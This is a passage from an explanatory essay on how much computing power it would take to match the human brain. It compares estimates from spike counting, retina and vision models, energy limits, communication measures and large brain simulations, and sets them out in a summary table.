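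### Learning, chemical signals and glia

So far, the synapses in the program have fixed strengths. A person can learn a new task in an afternoon, so a program that matches everything a brain can do also needs operations for learning.

The number of operations depends on how the brain learns, which neuroscientists don't agree on. In a Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, and each update takes perhaps three to five FLOPs. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the FLOPs needed to run a network that doesn't learn. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more complex synapse with several internal variables, some fast and some slow, which helps a network learn new things without erasing old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that a network of these synapses needs 2 to 30 times as many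 FLOPs as one with a single number per synapse.

He concludes that learning probably takes no more than 100 FLOPs per arriving spike, and possibly less than one, so including it doesn't extend his range. One reason is that many of the changes are slow. Adult mice, for example, gain and lose only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines over two weeks. But a slow change can depend on fast events. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to differences of a few milliseconds in the timing of spikes, and a program might have to track that timing continuously. If it had to update every synapse's learning variables every millisecond, each FLOP per update would add 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that learning could also take more computation because the brain may adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

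Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and change how whole groups of cells behave. These signals matter, but modeling them probably takes little computation because they are slow and imprecise. For example, a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of neuropeptides, one kind of these chemicals.

Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons. They mostly support and maintain the brain, but some also affect behaviour. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes keep track of failed attempts to swim and eventually make the fish give up. If modelling a glial cell took as many operations as modelling a neuron, including all of them would only about double the total. Each one also uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that it does less. Electrical synapses, where current flows directly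 from cell to cell, could add more. A program might have to update them every millisecond, so they would add little only if they were at least a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists generally treat them as minor.

### Noise, redundancy and shortcuts

The same method can also overestimate what a computer needs. Single neurons are unreliable, so brains often seem to use many of them to represent one quantity. According to a 2017 study by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. A computer doesn't have this noise, so it might be able to track those ten or so quantities and ignore the individual neurons. How much computation this would save depends on whether the finding holds during complicated behaviour. Carlsmith says he would have investigated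 this subject first if he had had more time.

Once researchers know what a circuit calculates, they may find a way to do the same calculation with far fewer operations. For example, one neuron in the locust helps the insect jump away from approaching objects. The neuron's dendrites and cell body seem to multiply by adding logarithms and converting the sum back. A detailed simulation of the cell's membrane would need many thousands of operations to get an answer that a processor can calculate directly with a few.

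Leaving out parts of the brain reduces the number of operations needed by less than it might seem. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have nearly normal intelligence. But the cerebellum has only about a tenth of the brain's mass, and probably a much smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons. People without one also often have trouble controlling their movements, so a program without an equivalent might not match the brain at tasks such as surgery or calligraphy.

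### Copying a brain and matching its performance

In a 2008 report on whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to copy a brain's mechanisms. Their estimates are much higher than Carlsmith's. They gave 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a simulation that also follows voltages and currents within each neuron, and 10²⁵ for one that adds the concentrations of chemicals in the cells. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants seemed to expect the necessary level to fall between the first and last of these, which differ by a factor of ten million. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

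These figures are rough. Carlsmith points out that the first doesn't seem to follow from the method Sandberg and Bostrom used for the others. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by ten FLOPs each and a thousand steps per second gives 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸.

An emulation takes more operations partly because it has to copy the brain's own methods. If a brain uses a thousand noisy neurons to represent one number, the emulation has to simulate a thousand noisy neurons too. And since nobody knows which details affect behaviour, a faithful copy has to include every detail that might.

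Counting events inside a computer chip can greatly overestimate its computing power. Carlsmith imagines someone who tries to measure a V100 graphics processor this way without understanding how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, the estimate is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip can perform. The estimate is too high because many transistors have to work together to perform one operation. Programmers have also simulated every transistor in the 6502, a 1970s processor. On a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster than the original's, their simulation ran at about a thousandth of the original's speed.

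Synapses aren't transistors, so dividing a brain estimate by 200,000 won't reliably give the right answer. An estimate can also be too low if its model leaves out something essential, because that model won't do the brain's job and may use fewer operations per second than a working model needs.

### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could match the brain's performance on tasks if it had the right software. On the same assumption, he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at less than 10%.

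The first figure is in the middle of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The second is half of what Beniaguev's network would need for 10¹¹ neurons, so Carlsmith expects that a computer can match the brain with less computation per neuron than that network uses. He also considered estimates based on the retina, the brain's energy use and its internal communication, but gave the mechanistic method the most weight.

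In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) says he is more persuaded by the arguments that computing power below his range would be adequate than by the arguments that more would be necessary.

Carlsmith's training is in philosophy, not neuroscience. He consulted more than 30 experts, but they were not a representative sample. He found some through other experts' recommendations or his own connections, and all had to be willing to discuss the question. He thinks this selection may have favoured people who expect the requirement to be low. Several also told him that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, how someone was trained, or wanting their own research to matter.

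### Why agreement between estimates means little

Many published estimates fall between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, but most of them multiply the number of synapses by a rate per synapse, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten spikes per second in 1989 and got 10¹⁶. Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second in 1999 and got 2 × 10¹⁶. Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses and Kurzweil assumed 20 times the rate, so their differences nearly cancelled out. If a spike at a synapse is the wrong thing to count, both estimates are wrong.

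A more exact neuron count does little to make the estimate more reliable, because the other inputs are less certain. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses each and 100 spikes per second gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶, or 86 petaFLOP/s at one FLOP per spike. The "86" comes from the neuron count and makes the result look more precise than it is. At 0.1 spikes per second, which fits the energy calculations better, the result is a thousand times smaller.

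Some recent papers adopt older figures without making a new estimate. Sharma expresses civilisations' computing power in "brain-equivalents" of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The range comes from a 2021 paper by William Levy and Victoria Calvert and from Sandberg and Bostrom, so its overlap with Carlsmith's range isn't new evidence. It also doesn't represent Sandberg and Bostrom very well, because it includes only their lowest estimate, 10¹⁵, which is for a model that averages over groups of neurons. Their next lowest is 10¹⁸. Sharma describes the figure as a rough yardstick and not as a claim about what it would take to reproduce a mind.

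Researchers can also estimate the number of digital minds without a figure for the brain's operations per second. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that earlier predictions counted basic operations, which requires knowing what a given number of operations means. Shiller mainly counts the roles that digital minds might fill, such as virtual friends and secretaries.

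Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, offer a new estimate. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in spheres, often only five or ten at a time, and found that many groups settled into long repeating patterns of activity. They propose that the brain stores and processes information in such patterns. To express this in FLOP/s, they treat either the effect of each spike or the amount of memory the brain can use per second as equal to several floating-point operations. The two conversions give maximums of 1.72 × 10¹⁸ and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

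Nobody has shown that a human brain is built from these spheres, and Ma and Guo say their proposed architecture is not well suited to floating-point operations. They argue that the higher figure is reasonable because it would make the brain 79% as efficient as physics allows. But a brain that did a thousandth as much computing on the same energy would also be within physical limits, so this can't show that their figure is right.

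## What do the retina, the energy budget and communication speed imply?

Every estimate based on spikes needs a guess about how many operations to count for each spike. Moravec avoided that guess by picking a part of the brain whose job computers could already do, counting the instructions a program used to do that job, and multiplying by how much bigger the whole brain is than that part. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Other researchers have started from the brain's energy use or from how fast it moves signals.

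### Moravec's retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec treated each ganglion cell as reporting on one patch of the image, either that brightness changes across it (an edge) or that it changes over time (motion). Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, and the retina seemed to process about ten images per second. So matching it takes:

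1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

A total of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows each of 10¹¹ neurons only 1,000, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

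Moravec's estimate for the whole brain had changed over the years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) reports that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits and got 10¹² operations per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. His figure for the retina stayed at 10⁹.

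That figure covers only some of the retina's work. Carlsmith lists other functions, such as adjusting to different light levels, anticipating where a moving object will be, and signalling when an expected flash doesn't come. Ten images per second may also be too few, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Barak Pearlmutter, an expert Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for edge and motion detection to be accurate, but even if they are, the total for the retina could still be too low.

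Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which would make the brain at least 30,000 times as large. Rahul Sarpeshkar's measurements imply a larger retina and a size ratio of about 4,000. The brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina, and has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which ratio he used, Moravec could have estimated anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

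He defended using volume by arguing that evolution can fill the same space with a few large neurons or many small ones, using about the same resources. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built differently, and preferred to count neurons. Volume also includes the long fibres that mostly carry signals between distant parts of the brain.

Even with the right ratio, the rest of the brain may not work like the retina. The retina probably changes less with learning. Its cells have fewer connections, and its signals mostly run in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. But Moravec argued that the retina may do more computing for its size than other tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that nothing about the retina is particularly simple compared with other circuits. So it isn't clear whether scaling up from the retina gives an estimate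 that is too high or too low.

### Two checks on Moravec's figure

Moravec thought the brain's memory supported his estimate of its speed. He put that memory at 100 terabytes, or 100 million megabytes, which is one megabyte for each of his 100 million MIPS. Computers had kept to about the same ratio for decades, because customers spent their next dollar on speed or memory, whichever they were short of. A Macintosh that ran at half a MIPS felt cramped with an eighth of a megabyte and intolerably slow with four megabytes.

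But Moravec only assumed one byte per synapse, and his estimate from the 1980s would have missed the ratio of one instruction per second per byte by a factor of ten. Computers no longer match that ratio either. The V100 graphics processor performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes of memory, or more than 3,000 FLOP/s per byte.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also used chess to check his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, though he wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that hardly anyone else could.

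Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so the fraction came from the estimate it was supposed to check. If Moravec had put the brain at 10 billion MIPS, he would have needed an efficiency of one in 3,000, which is also easy to believe of a brain that didn't evolve to play chess. Better programs have also reduced the computing that strong chess requires. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

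### Predicting what retinal cells do

In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of salamander ganglion cells responding to natural scenes. The predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, close to the maximum of 0.8 that the cells' own reliability allowed.

The network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs to predict one second of one cell's activity. Most of that computation is in the early layers, which many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only about 12% more in total, or roughly 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells take 10¹³ FLOP/s. But a typical experiment involves only 5 to 15 cells, and if ten cells share each network, the whole retina takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of 200 depending on how many cells share a network.

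Carlsmith uses the lower figure. He also estimates 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina from a 2017 network that Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells. Scaling both figures up by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

These networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec allowed for the retina, partly because they predict when individual cells will fire, which is harder than finding edges. In other ways they do less than a retina. Their inputs are small black-and-white images, they don't adapt to changing light, and researchers tested them on a narrow set of scenes.

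Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight, mainly because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large. A program that classifies full-colour photographs can process much larger images with about the same number of FLOP/s, though it probably does some of what the retina does and a lot that the retina doesn't. He still counts the retinal networks as weak evidence that the brain might need more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his mechanistic range.

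### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Image classifiers allow a similar comparison with the visual cortex. Some of their artificial neurons respond to edges and curves, as cells in the visual cortex do. In one study, a model based on such a classifier explained about half of the predictable variation in the firing of cells in monkeys' V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that includes the right label among its top five guesses for about 95% of photographs, roughly the same as a person who took the test. It uses 10⁹ FLOPs per photograph, so it needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match the speed at which people can recognise images, about ten per second.

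To scale up to the whole brain, he needs to know how much of it does the same job. Suppose the job takes 1% of the visual cortex, which has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Suppose also that a classifier as reliable as a person would need 100 times as much computing. The brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions give totals from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The multiplier is largely a guess. It has to account for the programs' weaknesses, such as poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of photos. On ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects, programs of this kind scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on other tests. Carlsmith uses a multiplier of 1,000 for his highest estimate and admits he pulled part of it "out of thin air".

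The share of the cortex may not have a right answer, so even a cautious estimate such as "at least a millionth" may be meaningless. V1 does more than process images. In mice, its activity also reflects the animal's movement and where it thinks it is in a maze. A person who recognises a dog may also see that it is about to bite. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

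This gives him a weak reason to doubt that his mechanistic range is much too low. To get a total well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, he would have to assume that EfficientNet-B2 uses about a thousandth of the computing needed to do the work of just 1% of V1, which seems extreme to him. Choosing a different task could change this, though. EfficientDet-D7, which also locates each object, uses 300 times as many FLOPs per image as EfficientNet-B2.

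### Drexler's case for less than 10¹⁵

According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler made several such comparisons and concluded in 2018 that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity".

Drexler compared the brain with Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that transcribed some recordings about as accurately as people did. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. He assumed that recognising speech takes at least 0.1% of the brain's activity, which puts the whole brain at no more than 10¹² FLOP/s. He also estimated that Google's translation system used 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence per second. If translation takes 1% of the brain's activity, the total is 10¹³ FLOP/s. His limit of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would still hold if both estimates were 100 times too low.

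Using several tasks makes the argument more persuasive, since an error about one shouldn't affect the others, but the estimates could all be wrong in the same way. While recognizing a friend's words, a listener also follows her argument, notices that she sounds tired and thinks of a reply. If people count all of that as speech recognition, they will overestimate the share of the brain it uses and underestimate the brain's total computation. If transcription alone took 0.001% of the brain, Deep Speech 2 would imply 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 10¹². Carlsmith reports Drexler's figures but didn't check them.

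### The energy limit

The limit method doesn't compare brains with programs at all. It starts from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the Thomas Landauer who measured memory) published in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to a known value, such as 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, which makes the device more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total disorder fall, so the device has to release heat into its surroundings. The least energy this can take is:

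E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, T is 310, so erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²² because it uses a minimum of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half the value the formula gives.

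Ordinary FLOPs erase bits. Adding two eight-bit numbers turns 16 bits into eight, so the computer erases at least eight bits unless it keeps a record of what it added. A computer at body temperature running on 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ eight-bit FLOPs per second. Current designs for multiplying eight-bit numbers erase about 512 bits each time, which lowers the limit to around 10¹⁹.

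But a limit on the bits a brain can erase limits the FLOP/s needed to match it only if the brain does no more than one FLOP's worth of useful computation per erased bit. In principle it could do much more, because some operations erase nothing. For example, a computer that adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum can work out the other, so it loses no information. Computers could do any calculation in this "reversible" way with modest extra time and memory. Paul Christiano pointed out to Carlsmith that if evolution had access to useful reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start.

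Several of Carlsmith's experts thought it unlikely that the brain uses reversible computing. The physicist Jess Riedel said that brains have to throw away a lot of information. Someone watching a rock fly towards her takes in trillions of photons, but she only needs to know whether to duck left or right. Reversible computing also requires hardware that wastes almost no energy, while a single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times kT. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) calculate that a neuron's computation is 10⁸ times less energy-efficient than physics allows.

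Christiano also offered a tighter upper limit. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP, its main fuel, per second. He was very confident that it needs at least ten of these molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which gives less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This argument doesn't use Landauer's principle. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but he finds arguments about the brain's wasteful hardware more convincing than the step from erased bits to FLOPs.

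The calculation also assumes that all 20 watts go to computing, but about 40% may go to upkeep, such as making proteins. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of Levy and Calvert's study, estimates that computation in the cortex uses only 0.1 watts, enough to erase at most 3 × 10¹⁹ bits per second. A brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than one at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), but this increase doesn't measure computing's full share because a resting brain is also computing.

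People sometimes treat such limits as estimates of what the brain does. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses Landauer's principle to suggest that the cortex "may perform" more than 1.2 × 10²¹ logical operations per second. Both this figure and the higher of Ma and Guo's two depend on the brain working close to the physical limit. If Levy and Calvert are right that neurons miss that limit by a factor of 10⁸, both figures are far too high.

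Energy can also give an estimate without Landauer's principle. In 1989 Ralph Merkle calculated that a spike uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to jump between two neighbouring gaps in an axon's insulation. He divided 10 watts by this figure to get 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second, and counted each jump as an operation. But a jump only moves a signal along, so Merkle was measuring communication.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

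Moving information often takes more energy than doing arithmetic with it. In a computer chip, adding two 32-bit numbers may take 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much, according to *Mitigating Communication Costs in Neural Networks* (2023). In the cortex, Levy and Calvert estimate in the preprint of their study that long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much as computation.

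AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by how fast they pass messages. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. In the standard test, a supercomputer searches a huge random network of points joined by lines, or "edges", and its score is the number of edges it follows each second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, treats neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, so a spike arriving at a synapse counts as one traversal:

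1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best supercomputer score in November 2014 was 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just inside this range.

There are good reasons to prefer this measure. Researchers can count spikes, which carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, but nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. Special-purpose chips can also make arithmetic much faster, but AI Impacts expects them to help less with communication. Communication increasingly limits computers as they get larger, because the number of connections they need grows faster than the number of processors.

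The comparison leaves out signals within neurons, and a spike may carry more information than one step in the test because its timing can matter. Each point in the test has about 32 edges, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 synapses. However, many of the brain's connections may be short, which would make them easier for a computer to handle than random ones. If AI Impacts' assumptions hold, a computer with the same score as the brain could pass enough messages for a simple brain simulation, but it might lack the processing power to run one.

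AI Impacts also converts the range into FLOP/s, using the ratio from eight supercomputers that performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. This gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. The calculation starts by multiplying the same two numbers as the estimates based on spikes, so it doesn't independently support them. It only replaces the guess of 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike with about 500, which reflects how engineers balanced computation and communication in those eight machines.

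Christiano suggested comparing the brain with a single chip. According to Carlsmith, Christiano's rough estimate is that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If the brain compares no better with the V100 in arithmetic than in communication, matching it should take no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But storing a byte for every synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together could perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the brain and the chip are compared by communication or by memory.

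### The estimates compared

Figures are in FLOP/s unless the table gives another unit.

| Method | Figure | Main assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes and firing decisions (Carlsmith) | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | Each spike at a synapse is worth 1 to 100 FLOPs | Nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters |
| An artificial network for every neuron (based on Beniaguev, Segev and London) | 2 × 10²¹ | Every neuron is as complicated as a large cortical cell | Smaller networks might do, and the brain may not use all this complexity |
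| Copying the brain's mechanisms (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸–10²⁵ | The computer has to work the way the brain does | Doing the same tasks may take far less |
| Switching operations (Moravec, 1970s) | 10¹² operations per second | Switching in a brain is comparable to switching in a circuit | The two kinds of switching may do different amounts of work |
| Retina and robot vision (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ instructions per second (10¹²–10¹⁵ with other ratios) | The whole brain is like 100,000 retinas | The program does only part of the retina's job |
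| Retina and artificial networks (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ | Predicting spikes takes networks this large | Nobody has shown that it does |
| Visual cortex and image classifiers (Carlsmith) | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ | Classifying images takes a known share of the brain | The share may have no clear meaning |
| Speech and translation (Drexler) | Less than 10¹⁵ | Each task takes at least a certain share of the brain | People do more than the programs when they listen or translate |
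| Landauer's limit (Carlsmith) | At most 7 × 10²¹ | Each erased bit does no more than one FLOP | The brain could compute without erasing bits |
| Energy per jump along an axon (Merkle) | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | Each jump counts as one operation | Jumps move signals and may compute nothing |
| Messages between neurons (AI Impacts) | 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, or about 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | A spike at a synapse is like one step in a network search | The conversion to FLOP/s depends on how engineers built eight supercomputers |
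| Communication compared with a V100 (Christiano) | At most 10¹⁴ | The brain is no better at arithmetic than at communication | Comparing memory gives an answer thousands of times higher |

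## What is lost when brain activity is converted into computer operations?

Unlike ordinary computers, brains have continuously varying signals, noisy cells, no central clock, and billions of neurons active at once. A computer can imitate something without resembling it, so these differences don't necessarily make an estimate in FLOP/s meaningless, although people often argue that they do. A phone can play a cello recording with no strings or bow, by sending the loudspeaker 44,100 numbers a second. The original sound was continuous and had no clock, but listeners can't hear the gaps between the numbers.

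A program can handle each of the ways the brain differs from a computer. It can update billions of neurons one at a time and get the same result as if they had changed together, provided it updates them all before simulating the next millisecond. It can also use time steps shorter than any delay that matters. Limited precision is enough for continuous voltages, because noise obscures the smallest differences. If a neuron's voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts and changes below 0.1 millivolts have no reliable effect, about 1,000 values are enough, which takes ten bits. The program can simulate the noise with random numbers.

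Tiny differences between a brain and its copy may grow until the two produce completely different spikes. As Carlsmith reports, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom accept that this rules out a strict simulation, but point out that brains already work despite a lot of noise. A person can add 58 and 23 on two different days and get 81 each time, even though her brain won't produce the same spikes.

This argument shows that imitation is possible, but it doesn't show that imitation would take few operations. An analog circuit can add two electric currents by joining two wires. According to Rahul Sarpeshkar's figures, cited by Carlsmith, multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes four to eight transistors in an analog circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one. If neurons use many physical shortcuts like these, a computer could need far more operations than one would estimate from the number of spikes.

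The argument also holds only if computers can do the brain's tasks. Most scientists accept that they can, but the physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical understanding involves something no algorithm can do. If he is right, no number of FLOP/s would be enough. Because Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs, his estimate does not address whether a machine that matched a person would be conscious.

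### Why the brain has no single figure

A chip's speed in FLOP/s has a clear meaning because engineers built circuits that do floating-point arithmetic. The brain has no such circuits, so anyone estimating a FLOP/s figure for it must first decide how closely a computer has to copy the brain.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) uses the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, home computers running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, though some games needed special fixes. A programmer who later tried to copy the console perfectly struggled to make his program run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz computer. So the console was "equivalent" to a computer with about eight or 1,000 times its clock speed, depending on how exact the copy had to be.

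The post argues that a program using the brain's methods directly would need far less computing than a simulation of its neurons. It allows for a reduction of perhaps a factor of 100 but doesn't justify that number.

Carlsmith looked for a definition that would give the brain a single figure and, when applied to a V100 chip, would give the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the chip actually performs. A definition that requires copying every low-level part fails this test, because simulating all the chip's transistors takes far more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A definition that requires only a high-level resemblance is too loose, because it could accept a program that divides its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, but uses completely different methods from the brain's within each half.

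Nick Beckstead suggested that every state of the program should match a state of the brain, and that the program should move between states as the brain does. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work, but worries that the answer would depend on which operations count as basic. Nobody has shown that a good definition of the brain's FLOP/s is impossible. Until someone finds one, it makes sense to ask how many FLOP/s a particular model of the brain needs, but not how many the brain has.

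### Why simulations run far below a chip's top speed

A synapse both stores its strength and applies it to arriving spikes. A computer chip usually keeps numbers in memory and has to move them to the circuits that do arithmetic, which can leave those circuits idle.

A V100 GPU can do 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second but can fetch only 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so it must do 100 FLOPs per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. A simple brain simulation does about one FLOP per byte, because it fetches a synapse's strength and adds it to a total. If 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second, one V100 can do the additions, but fetching the strengths takes 100 V100s. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses takes 3,000 or more V100s, which at that rate would use only about 1/3,000 of their arithmetic capacity.

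Eugene Izhikevich's 2005 simulation had 10¹¹ neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses. The connections wouldn't fit in memory, so the simulation recreated them at every time step. A program can do this by following a fixed rule that gives the same connections each time, but it has to store any changes that experience makes to a synapse. According to *large brain simulations*, a web page that reposts a description of the model, the brain-sized version left out such changes, so it couldn't learn.

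In *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, a repost of his own account, Izhikevich reports that simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days on 27 processors. At 3 gigahertz, those processors ran for about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles in total. His neuron model needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to simulate 10¹¹ neurons for one second. If each neuron also fired once and each arriving spike took one FLOP, the total would be 2.3 × 10¹⁵. The processors therefore used about 150 cycles per operation, though such a processor can do at least one operation per cycle. Recreating the connections and waiting for memory probably accounted for much of the difference.

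A supercomputer's top speed can overstate the arithmetic a brain simulation needs. In 2013, researchers in Japan and Germany used the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. One simulated second took 40 minutes. At its top speed of about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the K computer could have performed more than two million FLOPs per synapse in those 40 minutes. Even 100 FLOPs per synapse for every simulated millisecond would have required only 100,000 per synapse.

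Part of the problem is getting each spike to the right processors. The neuroscientist Markus Diesmann told R&D World that efficiently checking whether a spike was relevant to a processor took one bit of that processor's memory per neuron in the network. That is 125 megabytes per processor for a billion neurons and nearly 11 gigabytes for 86 billion, and every additional processor needs its own copy. Diesmann was describing the method simulations used at the time, and other methods may need less memory.

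Brain activity is also sparse. If neurons fire once a second on average, only about one in 1,000 fires in any millisecond. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, full tables of numbers, but nearly all the numbers representing brain activity would be zeros. A program can skip the zeros, but it then has to fetch the remaining numbers from scattered places in memory, which is slow.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports how much time this can save in practice. The simulation had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Each simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. Firing more than four times as often therefore less than doubled the running time. If this trend continued at lower rates, each simulated second would still take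 about 50 seconds with no neurons firing.

Some of those 50 seconds are spent checking whether each neuron should fire, which Carlsmith counts separately. But his synapse estimate counts operations only when a spike arrives, so a computer that saves this little time when neurons are quiet would need to be much faster than the estimate suggests.

Engineers can also build computers that work more like brains. Sharp, Petersen and Furber describe one, SpiNNaker, in *Real-Time Million-Synapse Simulation of Rat Barrel Cortex*. It uses many low-power processors and sends messages between them in a way that imitates branching axons. Prototypes with about 1,000 processors could simulate 50,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in real time. At the same ratio, simulating 10¹⁴ synapses would take two billion processors, though later versions could fit more synapses on each processor.

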